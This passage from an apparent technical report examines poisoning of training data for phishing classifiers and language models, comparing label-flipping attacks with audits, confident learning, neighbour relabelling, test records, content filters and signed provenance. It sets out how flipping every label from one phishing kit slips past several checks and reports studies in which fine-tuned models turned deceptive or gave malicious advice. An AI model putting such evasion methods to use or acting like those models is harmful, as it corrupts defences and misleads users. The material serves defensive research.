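In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, *m* was close to zero because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Everything the model saw after the trigger was gibberish, whether it read 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The attacker only needed enough documents for the model to learn the pattern, which for gibberish was somewhere between 100 and 250.

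A phishing page marked "benign" usually resembles many correctly labelled pages. Suppose an intruder mislabels 250 of 1,000 fake sign-in pages for one bank as "benign", leaving 750 correctly labelled, so 25% of the labels are false. If the builder collects ten times as many correctly labelled pages, that share falls to about 3%, and the intruder needs 2,500 false labels to bring it back to 25%. More correct data weakens this attack, although it would do little against one that used a rare trigger.

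The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues don't contradict this. They increased the clean data a hundredfold, but the extra examples were harmless instructions. Only the harmful requests that the model refused could directly contradict the poison, and there was always one of these for each poisoned example. These requests also lacked the trigger, so the model could learn to refuse without the trigger and comply when it was present. The experiments never tested what happens when correct answers to the same kind of input outnumber the false ones.

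Correct examples can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that they had marked with a white patch and falsely labelled "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When they tested the classifier on these other kinds with the patch added, it called 9.8% of them "7". When the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched examples of the same digits they had mislabelled, the figure rose to 60.5%.

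Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns what the false label depends on from the contrast between patched and clean examples. Without the clean examples, it can attribute the label to the digits themselves. Seeing the same digits correctly labelled without the patch lets it attribute the false label to the patch instead. They found similar effects in language models, and in one of those experiments the effect disappeared when they removed the trigger from the poisoned examples.

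A phishing kit can fall between these cases. If an intruder flips the label on every record from a kit with distinctive code, no correctly labelled record contains that code, so it works like a trigger. The number of flipped labels then matters more than their share of the whole dataset, and correct labels on other phishing pages might help the model learn the exception. But if an uncompromised feed supplies correctly labelled records from the same kit, or if other kits share its code, correct labels again compete with the false ones.

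Another reason not to treat 250 as a threshold for labels is that each poisoned document in the pretraining experiment contained hundreds of random tokens for the model to learn from, while a flipped label may be a single word. One poisoned document can therefore affect training very differently from one flipped label.

None of these experiments directly tests how the share of false phishing labels affects a language model. The results from Graf and colleagues also fit the simple formula imperfectly. At the lowest poison rate, the effect before tuning was nearly four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. The comments in that study had no trigger, so one might expect the same share of poison to have about the same effect at every model size.

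The number of poisoned tokens explains this better than their share of the data. Each model's training data contained about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01% rate, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at the 0.001% rate. The effects were 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the shares differed tenfold. This could be because the test questions had the same form as the planted comments, and few ordinary web pages compare those companies in that form, so little other training data would have counteracted the comments. Larger models may also learn more from the same number of examples, and the study can't separate these explanations.

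The formula also assumes that true and false examples are mixed together. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight language models on text that gave some countries false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The correct answers had presumably appeared many times in the pretraining data, so false examples that arrive later can have more effect than their share of all the training data suggests. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

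The false capitals had much less effect on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked each model yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to choose a country's capital from eight options. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with models trained on false statements than with models trained on true ones. Conversely, some facts that a model still got right when asked directly led to more wrong choices. Asking a model whether an address belongs to a bank may therefore be a poor test of whether it would let a user sign in there.

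### When wrong security advice affects other behaviour

False answers in instruction data may change how a model behaves on other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), this did not happen when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

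Wrong advice in ordinary language can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in several subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. All the datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than absurd ones. This matters for phishing data because an answer that calls a convincing fake email safe is also subtly wrong.

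*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of good general answers and bad security advice, some of which dismissed real threats. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests on other subjects. But it gave misaligned answers when the prompts also asked it to explain things as if to a complete beginner, a request that resembled the setting of the security advice. It gave more of these answers as the share of bad advice in its training data increased.

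This is good evidence that wrong security advice can affect answers on other subjects, at least in related contexts, but weaker evidence that flipped phishing labels would do the same. A model that reads a page and outputs "benign" learns a narrower task than one that writes a paragraph of bad advice, and wrong answers made up a much larger share of the data in these experiments than a few hundred flipped labels would in a large dataset.

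The kind of damage may also depend on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. The paper calls the cause of such wide effects an open question, so nobody can say with confidence whether mislabelled phishing examples would have them too.

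### Scam addresses in the output of commercial models

In November 2024, someone asked ChatGPT to write a program for buying cryptocurrency. The program sent the private key of his digital wallet to a scam site, and he lost about $2,500. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a large test of how often commercial models put scam addresses in the code they write.

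The researchers started with two lists of known scam sites and removed those they couldn't load, which left 28,570 pages. They had language models write programming requests based on what the pages offered, then gave about 265,000 of these requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. They used three detection services to check the addresses in the resulting programs. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

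Ordinary programming requests would almost certainly produce a lower rate, since the researchers based every request on a scam page. Of the 3,133 approved requests that led all four models to produce malicious code, 1,968 (63%) mentioned a scam address or domain. In many of these cases, the models may have copied the address from the request without having learned it in training.

Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark from 1,559 of the requests that all four models had failed. Only 400 of these mentioned a scam address or domain. They used it to test seven models released in 2025, which produced malicious code for between 12.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 43.8% (DeepSeek-chat v3.1) of the requests. The newer models therefore shared many of the older ones' failures, but these rates don't reliably measure how often users would encounter them. Gemini's rate was low largely because of refusals.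 About 22% of the programs it did write contained a scam address, close to GPT-5's 23%.

The researchers conclude that adversaries have poisoned training data on a large scale, "intentionally or not". But they tested the models' output, not their training data. Scammers publish pages to deceive people, and a scraper can collect those pages even if nobody meant to influence a model. Unfiltered scams are enough to explain the results, so the study is not evidence of deliberate data poisoning.

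Some of the addresses may not have been in the training data. The models produced 62 domains that were missing from the scam lists, and the maintainer of one list later confirmed that they were malicious. Chen and colleagues infer that these sites had probably been active for more than a year, since the models' training data ended before August 2024. But a model can also invent a plausible address that a scammer has registered since the data ended.

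The wallet theft is stronger evidence of a deliberate campaign. Security researchers found that the scammers had spread false documentation for their service across several popular sites for programmers, which shows that they wanted people to find and trust the address. They may also have hoped that language models would repeat it, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the documentation would also have helped them deceive programmers directly.

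## Finding wrong labels by audit

A label audit checks labels against independent evidence to find the wrong ones. In the simplest kind, an auditor draws records at random and judges each page by eye. Suppose an intruder has flipped the labels on all 500 records from one phishing kit in a dataset of 1,000,000, as in the earlier example. If the auditor checks *n* records, the chance of drawing at least one of the 500 is

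1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*n*

An auditor would need to check about 5,990 pages to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one with a flipped label. At a minute per page, that is roughly 100 hours, far more than the one to three hours that Dalton and colleagues allow. In three hours, the auditor could check 180 pages and would have about a 9% chance of drawing one.

An auditor who draws a flipped record may also fail to recognize it as part of an attack. If 2% of the labels are wrong for innocent reasons, 5,990 checks will turn up about 120 honest errors and 3 planted ones. The planted ones look like ordinary mistakes unless the auditor notices that all three pages came from the same kit. An auditor who only corrects the errors will fix 3 flipped labels and leave 497, and the filter will still let the kit's pages through.

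### Choosing which records to check

The auditor can do better by sampling where the flipped labels are more concentrated. In the table's hypothetical case, ten scraper machines each produced 100,000 records, and all 500 flipped records came from one machine. Of the records labelled "benign", 5,000 name the bank that the kit imitates, including the 500 flipped ones.

| Group that the auditor samples | Flipped records in the group | Checks for a 95% chance of drawing one |
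|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 500 of 1,000,000 | 5,990 |
| Everything labelled "benign" | 500 of 900,500 | 5,394 |
| Output of the compromised machine | 500 of 100,000 | 598 |
| "Benign" pages that name the bank | 500 of 5,000 | 29 |
| Near-identical pages from the kit | 500 of 500 | 1 |

Sampling only "benign" records saves little work, but it avoids most of the honest errors, which tend to put harmless pages under "phishing".

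The figure of 598 applies only if the auditor already suspects the right machine. Checking all ten machines this thoroughly takes 5,980 checks, about as many as sampling the whole dataset. Grouping by machine therefore helps when other evidence narrows the search, such as a security advisory about software that only one machine runs. Grouping by brand has the same limit, since 29 checks for each of 200 brands would come to 5,800.

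Dalton and colleagues group near-identical pages, which saves work even when an auditor has no particular suspect. Each of their one-hour inspections covered 60 groups of pages with similar code and 50 with similar titles. But they inspect the largest groups first, and in a dataset of a million records, a group of 500 pages could come after hundreds of larger groups of error pages and parked domains.

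An auditor looking for flipped labels might do better to start with the most unusual groups of pages. If an intruder has flipped half the labels on pages from one phishing kit, a program can find them as a group of near-identical pages with conflicting labels. Flipping all the labels removes the conflict but leaves 500 copies of one sign-in page on unrelated domains, all labelled "benign". This pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, because many legitimate sites use the same webmail or blogging software and so have nearly identical sign-in pages.

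Grouping records by source can be even quicker. A single database query will find records with a phishing feed as their source but "benign" as their label. This works only if the intruder left the source field alone, and an intruder who had compromised the import program could have changed both the source and the label.

### Confident learning

A program can also choose which records a person should check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method that compares each label with a model's prediction. It has three steps:

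1. **Predict each label from other records.** The program divides the dataset into parts, usually four in their experiments. It trains a model on three parts, uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this until every record has a prediction. The predictions are "out-of-sample", which means that each comes from a model that did not train on that record.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "phishing" is the mean predicted probability of phishing among all records labelled "phishing". The program calculates the threshold for "benign" in the same way.
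3. **Flag the conflicts.** The program flags a record if its predicted probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. If a record reaches more than one threshold, the program goes by the class with the highest probability.

Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is too confident about one class, because its inflated probabilities also raise that class's threshold. If a record reaches no threshold, the program leaves it alone.

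Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for phishing and 0.95 for benign. Someone has mislabelled a fake bank page as "benign", but the other pages from the same phishing kit are labelled correctly. The model has learned from those pages and gives this one a 0.92 probability of phishing. Since 0.92 is above 0.85, the program flags the record.

For one page from the kit whose 500 labels are all false, the model that predicts the label has trained on about 375 other pages from the kit, all labelled "benign". It gives the page a 0.97 probability of being benign, which agrees with the false label, so the program counts the record as correct. Out-of-sample prediction keeps the model from memorising a record's own label, but the model can still learn the same false label from similar records.

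Flipping fewer labels does not help the auditor much. In the ideal case, the program stops flagging the false labels once the intruder has flipped more than 15% of the kit's labels, which takes its phishing score below 0.85. The filter in the earlier example passes the kit only when at least half the labels are false, so the program misses any attack large enough to get past that filter. If the kit's resemblance to other phishing raises its score, the program can find the false labels more easily, but the filter is also more likely to block the kit.

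The method misses such attacks because Northcutt and colleagues assume that a label's chance of being wrong depends on the true class and not on the individual record. This is reasonable for many honest mistakes. In a collection of photographs, for example, people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub", whichever leopard it is. An intruder who flips every label from one kit and none from the others breaks this assumption.

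The method does fairly well on errors of the expected kind. Northcutt and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing 20% of the labels. It found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the photographs it flagged were mislabelled. These figures imply that it also flagged about 11% of the correctly labelled photographs.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem when false labels are rare. If a million records contained 500 false labels, the program would, at the same rates, flag 430 of them along with about 106,000 correct labels. There would probably be fewer false alarms than that, because a model trained on cleaner labels makes better predictions, but a person might still have to review hundreds of records to find each false label.

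People do not always consider the labels that confident learning flags to be wrong. When Northcutt and colleagues inspected 500 flagged records in ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, 58% had a real problem. Some of these photographs fitted more than one label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch between the errors that confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 and those that people recognised.

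### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes another approach, which corrects labels without training a model on them. A program represents each record as a list of numbers and finds the *k* records closest to it. If a large enough share of those neighbours have the same label, the program gives the record that label; otherwise it leaves the record unchanged. The operator chooses the required share, which must be at least half, and can repeat the process until no labels change.

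Suppose *k* is 10 and the required share is 0.5. If a phishing page labelled "benign" has eight neighbours labelled "phishing" and two labelled "benign", the program correctly changes its label to "phishing". But if the page comes from the kit with 500 flipped labels, all ten of its neighbours are probably from the same kit and also labelled "benign", so the program keeps the false label.

The method can help the attacker. Suppose an intruder flips 300 of the kit's 500 labels. A typical page from the kit then has six neighbours labelled "benign" and four labelled "phishing", so the program will change most of the 200 correct labels to "benign" as well. Requiring a 0.8 share of neighbours to agree before changing a label would prevent much of this, but would also leave more false labels uncorrected elsewhere.

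The published results are good, but they come from small datasets with scattered flips. Paudice and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 100 records from each of three datasets, which covered breast cancer, handwritten digits, and spam and legitimate email. They then flipped the labels that would do the most damage. Flipping 20% of the labels raised errors to 2.8 times their normal level for breast cancer, 6.0 times for digits and 4.5 times for email. After relabelling, errors were close to normal for email and breast cancer and only slightly higher for digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, because it changed some correct labels.

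Paudice and colleagues expected the most damaging flips to leave mislabelled records deep among correctly labelled records of the other class. They used a separate set of 100 trusted records to choose *k*. The flipped kit fits well with a case they left for future work, in which poisoned records "collude towards the same objective".

### Features that never learned the false labels

How the program measures similarity also affects whether a record's neighbours reveal a false label. Many checks use a classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes from an input before assigning a label. If the classifier was trained on the false labels, its features may place a mislabelled record among genuine examples of the label it was wrongly given.

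In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured this effect using FLIP, an existing attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, without putting the trigger into any training image. With 3% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, the model misclassified 99.7% of the targeted images when the trigger was present.

They ran the same nearest-neighbour check on different features and measured how often it rated a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. In an attack that made dogs look like cats to the model, the check scored 54.6% on the poisoned model's own features. It scored 96.7% on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels, and 99.5% on features from a model trained with clean labels. The poisoned labels, not the type of model, had therefore ruined the features.

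Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious images, trained a new model on the rest and tested the backdoor again. All the checks in the table used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images in each attack, just under 6% of the dataset. The prototype check compares each image with the average image of each class.

| Check before retraining | Attack success, trucks as deer | Attack success, dogs as cats |
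|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Class prototypes | 0.2% | 25.7% |

In the dog attack, confident learning was slightly better than the prototype check at ranking false labels above correct ones (95.9% against 95.1%), but it left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place. When deletions are limited, only the top-ranked examples are removed, and the prototype check put more false labels among them. A check with a higher detection score can therefore protect the model less well.

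The checks also differ in how many correctly labelled images they delete. To find 90% of the false labels, the prototype check would delete 69 correct images in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack. A method that needs less computation, which looks for labels that the poisoned model fits badly, would delete 14,382 and 29,393 of the dataset's 50,000 images.

The prototype check lost its advantage when the attacker knew about it and chose flips it was likely to miss. It then found only 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack, while the nearest-neighbour check found 58.5%.

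All of these experiments used one image dataset, and DINOv2 had already learned to recognise similar images from the web. A phishing auditor would need a comparable model for web pages. That model alone would not solve the problem of the flipped kit, because the neighbours would still have false labels. Checking many more neighbours might solve it. With *k* at 2,000, at most 499 of a page's neighbours could come from the kit, and correctly labelled phishing pages might outnumber them. But a bank's few genuine sign-in pages could also have hundreds of imitations as neighbours, and the same check might label the genuine pages "phishing".

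### Other feeds and later lookups

Checks that rely on a dataset's own labels fail when an intruder has changed enough of those labels. Checks against evidence from outside the dataset avoid this problem, unless the intruder has altered that evidence too.

A second phishing feed is the easiest source to check against, because a program can compare every address in the dataset with it. The feed doesn't need to be complete. If it lists 30% of the pages from the flipped kit, it will contradict about 150 "benign" labels, and that many contradictions about near-identical pages would be hard to dismiss as chance.

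An address's absence from the second feed is much weaker evidence that the page is harmless. *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification* (2025) combined verdicts from many companies that scan web addresses and found that a majority vote would label every address "benign", because only a minority of scanners flag any given malicious address. The researchers instead used addresses that at least nine companies had flagged to identify the most reliable scanners. They labelled an address "benign" only if none of those scanners had flagged it. This is much better than a majority vote, but it may favour companies that copy one another, because it measures each scanner against the scanners' own consensus.

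Çolhak and colleagues warn that newly created phishing pages can pass both of the services they used to screen benign addresses. Checking the addresses again after a few weeks might catch those pages if someone has reported them by then. It could also expose flipped labels on pages that at first appeared in only one feed.

The auditor should look up the address again rather than rely on revisiting the page, since takedowns and cloaking can mislead an auditor as well as a scraper. A hosting company's notice that it removed the page for phishing would still be useful evidence.

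Storing a copy of each page solves much of this problem. Çolhak and colleagues keep the raw evidence for each page so that other researchers can re-examine it. They note that some of the most widely used phishing datasets contain only tables of precalculated features, such as the length of the address. An auditor who doubts a label in one of those tables has no stored page to check it against.

### Human experts and voting models

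Human experts can judge pages that no feed has listed, but having them check a million records is too expensive. Several language models can label every record first, so that the experts check only those the models label differently.

In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) used this method to label 70,015 prompts rather than web pages. Some prompts asked a language model to produce phishing material, and others were legitimate requests. Five freely available models classified each prompt three times. The researchers took each model's most common answer, then the majority of those five answers. The models did not reach consensus on 2,889 prompts (4.12%), so five cybersecurity experts labelled those, also by majority.

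The models agreed with one another about 95.5% of the time. To allow for agreement by chance, Mishra and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa is 0.9141, based on a chance agreement of 0.479. With only two labels, chance agreement can't be below 0.5, but using 0.5 would lower kappa only to 0.91. Five votes between two labels also can't tie, so it isn't clear why some prompts had no majority. Both would make sense if models sometimes gave an answer other than the two labels.

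| Model | Agreement with the reference labels | Legitimate prompts called phishing | Phishing prompts called legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 96.81% | 5.40% | 0.99% |
| Mistral Small | 96.24% | 6.37% | 1.13% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 95.08% | 5.83% | 4.00% |
| Phi-3 | 89.24% | 20.73% | 0.79% |
| Llama 3.1 | 86.57% | 25.97% | 0.87% |

High agreement is good evidence that the labels are correct only if the models make different mistakes. If five models each missed 4% of phishing prompts independently, a majority vote would miss only about 0.06%. If they all missed the same prompts, the vote would still miss 4%, and the experts would never see those prompts because the models had agreed. Mishra and colleagues found that several models wrongly classified legitimate requests for advice on recognising phishing as phishing. They had also given every model the same instructions, including one to answer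 "phishing" when in doubt.

Models that never trained on the dataset have an important advantage in an audit because they haven't learned its false labels. They may recognise the flipped kit as phishing even if every record from it is labelled "benign". False alarms are again the difficulty. If Gemma 2 had the same 5.40% false-alarm rate on web pages, it would flag about 48,600 of the 900,000 benign pages in the example dataset. The auditor could still find the kit by grouping similar flagged pages, since the kit would appear as hundreds of near-identical pages.

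A model fine-tuned on data similar to what it audits may judge the labels less independently. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a fine-tuned version of Gemma to audit 54,743 emails and flagged those whose labels the model disagreed with at more than 91% confidence. It flagged 22% of a phishing dataset, 17% of emails from the company Enron and 1% of a spam collection. Nobody checked the flagged emails by hand, so these percentages could include the model's mistakes as well as wrong labels. The paper also describes the Enron emails as its training corpus, so the model may have learned from some of the labels it was auditing.

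### Test records with known labels

An operator can test the collection pipeline directly by sending through it pages whose correct labels are already known. For example, the operator could put harmless copies of phishing pages on its own domains, arrange for them to enter through the usual feed, and check what label each one has when it reaches storage. If an intruder flips a share *r* of phishing labels at random, the chance that at least one of *m* test records comes back with a false label is

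1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

If the intruder flips 20% of the labels, 14 test records with known labels give a 95% chance of detection. If the intruder flips 0.5%, which is 500 out of 100,000, the operator needs 598 test records for the same chance. These tests produce almost no false alarms, because an uncompromised pipeline should return the known label.

If the intruder flips the label of every page built from one phishing kit, a single test page from that kit will reveal the attack, but even a thousand test pages from other kits will not. The operator therefore needs test pages from many current kits, particularly those that imitate the brands it most wants to protect.

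The test also covers only the steps that the test records pass through while the operator is checking them. An intruder with stolen storage credentials could flip labels on older records without affecting any new test record. To have some chance of noticing this, the operator could leave test records in storage and reread them every few weeks. The operator must keep the list of test records away from the machines under test and remove the records before training.

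An operator can also use known labels to check what a trained model has learned, but only by looking at each group separately. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), researchers flipped 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, from "truck" to "car" in data for a vehicle classifier. The poisoned model called 95.7% of trucks cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so getting every truck wrong could have lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The attack was surprisingly effective, since the 48 flips would have covered only about a sixth of the trucks. For a phishing filter, the equivalent test is to report the detection rate for each kit or brand as well as the overall rate.

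### What each check takes on trust

Every audit relies on something that an intruder might also have changed.

| Check | What must still be honest |
|---|---|
| Random or grouped sampling | The stored pages, the grouping information and the person judging the pages |
| Confident learning | Most labels on similar records |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Most labels among a record's neighbours, and the trusted records used to choose the settings |
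| Class prototypes on outside features | The outside model, and enough labels in each class to give a fair average |
| Second feed or later lookup | The stored address, the other feed and the program that makes the comparison |
| Human experts | The stored evidence and most of the experts |
| Voting models | The stored content and most of the models, none of which should have learned from the false labels |
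| Test records | The operator's private list of correct answers, and the program that reads the labels back |

An intruder on the scraper's server probably could not influence an outside feed or a group of experts, but one with full administrative rights might be able to change the comparison program or the auditor's report, so it is safer to run the audit from a separate machine with separate credentials. The auditor must also read the same copy of the labels as the training program, because a clean copy would make even a badly poisoned dataset look fine.

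### Filters that look for suspicious content

Developers of language models often have no separate labels to audit. They can filter the text itself for signs of poisoning, but in recent tests these filters performed poorly when the poisoned text was well written.

Some filters remove text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, because it is often garbled. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested this on biased answers planted in instruction data. The planted answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean ones, so a filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would tend to remove clean answers first.

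Another filter removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this filter on 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned. Deleting the hardest half of the data removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as deleting half at random.

Tools that look for unusual text did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The researchers ran three of them on the requests, the answers, and both together, and in most of these tests the tools found no poisoned examples. The best F1 score was 0.378. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant training data.

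The filters that prepare web text for pretraining have the same weakness. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compared three published sets of poisoned data with their clean versions. The shares that passed filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes more of the poisoned version passed. The researchers also tested text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies deliberately false material for AI scrapers to collect. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

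Poisoning may succeed even against a defender with unusual advantages. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a poisoning method against six defences that filter or alter the training data. One version of the defences had access to a clean copy of the poisoned dataset and could be tuned to the difference between the two, which no real defender could expect. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive such defences.

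Some filters catch poison, particularly when the attacker has not tried to hide it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make the documents look normal. *TraceGuard* (2026) offers better evidence that filters can work. Its filter looks for unusual relationships between features of an example, and it found at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 test datasets that combined several kinds of data, such as images and text. Three other filters found an average of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on the same datasets. A phishing record also has several parts that could be compared, such as its text, screenshot and address, but if an intruder has changed only the label, those parts will still match.

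## Verifying where data came from

Source verification checks that a record is what its stated source served and that no one altered it afterwards. It can expose a flipped label without an auditor having to judge whether the label suits the page. However, the operator needs a trustworthy original for comparison, and getting one is most of the difficulty.

### Hashes of pages and records

With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so a matching hash shows that a later copy is identical to the original.

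Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what an address serves after a dataset has listed it. The person who compiles the dataset publishes a hash of each item beside its address. Anyone who downloads the item later computes its hash again and discards it if the hashes differ. A match proves that the downloader and the compiler received the same file, but that file may already have been poisoned if an attacker controlled the address when the compiler visited it.

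Checking hashes can discard harmless images, because pages change for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of captioned images, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the available images, although the researchers had looked for the attack it is meant to prevent in this dataset and had not found it.

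A perceptual hash, which tends to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would save many of those images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

A hash also protects only the data it was computed from. One release of the LAION-5B image dataset included hashes of each address and caption, but not of the image. In phishing records, the hash often covers the page but not the label. To protect the label, the operator has to hash the address, capture time, page and label together.

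For a million records, the operator can combine the hashes in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its final hash changes if anyone alters a single label. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that after a legitimate correction to one record, the operator needs to recompute only the hashes on the path from that record to the final hash, about 20 in this case. The operator can keep copies of the final hash in several places that an intruder in the storage system can't reach.

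### Delays against short-lived edits

Hashes don't stop frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, because the snapshot itself contains the false text. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots to counter frontrunning.

Wikipedia could visit its articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when the program will reach a particular one. Editors of the English edition take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours, the share of articles that would escape a single malicious edit would be about

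1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a while before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits with a wait of one day, compared with 50% with a wait of five minutes.

Both methods depend on someone noticing the edit. An attacker could choose a quiet article or a language with few moderators, restore the edit from another account, or make a change too subtle for a human reader to question.

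People who build phishing datasets can't delay fetching a page, because it may disappear within hours, but they can wait to label it "benign" until a later lookup of its address.

### Signed records of each step

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly that file.

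in-toto's *Getting started* explains how a free framework of that name uses signatures to connect the steps of a process. The project's owner signs a "layout", which lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files each step may use and produce. Whenever a step runs, in-toto writes a signed record of the command and the files. In a phishing pipeline, the layout could require the labelling program to work on exactly the pages that the scraper produced. If someone replaced a page between those two steps, the files would not match and verification would fail. It would also fail if an unauthorised machine had carried out a step.

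in-toto records only the files that the operator tells it to record, and by default it allows any file that no rule forbids. Suppose an operator lists the captured pages as inputs to the labelling step but forgets the file of verdicts from the phishing feed. An intruder could change "phishing" to "benign" in that file without breaking the chain.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry standard that grades how far to trust such records. It has three levels for the process of building software:

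| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the software | Mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

The SLSA standard was written for software, but its levels also apply to a scraper. At the lowest level, the scraper writes "fetched by machine 3" into each record, but an intruder on any machine could write the same thing. At the highest, a separate platform starts the scraper, observes which version runs and signs the result with a key that the scraper can't read. Even the highest level doesn't guarantee that the developers wrote secure code or that the producer is honest.

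In *Atlas* (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name), Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs apply signed records to every stage from data preparation to deployment. Each step runs on trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of its machine and can report which code is running. This makes it harder for an outside company to alter a step it performs for someone else. They cite an earlier test in which such hardware slowed language models by less than 10%. The design still relies on the hardware having no known flaws and on the signed records being stored by an honest operator.

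Checking signatures can also be slow, because the computer has to hash every file. Gan and Ghodsi moved this work to the graphics processors that train the model, which sped it up by as much as 180 times for datasets. At that speed, a developer can check data every time a program loads it, which would also catch changes made after the download.

### Content credentials

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed information to a file about where it came from and how it was edited. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, the standard began as a response to deepfakes and spread first in photography and journalism.

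Content credentials can show who published an item. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with partner agencies, recommends them for tracking data but warns that they don't show whether an item is true. A criminal can sign a fake sign-in page as easily as a bank can sign a real one. If a phishing kit includes an unaltered copy of a bank's signed logo, the logo's credentials will still be valid. Missing credentials are only weak evidence that a page is fake, since many legitimate pages have none.

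### What a compromised scraper can sign

Hashes and signatures can only reveal changes made to a file after they were created. An intruder who controls the scraper when it saves a page can store a false version, hash it and sign it with the scraper's own key. Later checks will pass because the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

Keeping the key on a separate platform solves only part of this problem. If the intruder installs a different scraper, the signed record will identify that scraper instead of the approved one. But the Crawl4AI flaws let outsiders run commands through the official version, so a platform could correctly certify that the approved scraper had produced a file, even if the file was false. LiteLLM's October compromise was similar, because the company's own release system built and signed the malicious version.

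*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed provenance as proof of anything beyond the properties it covers. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the data provider's signing is secure, so their system protects data on its way to the user but can't make data from a compromised provider trustworthy.

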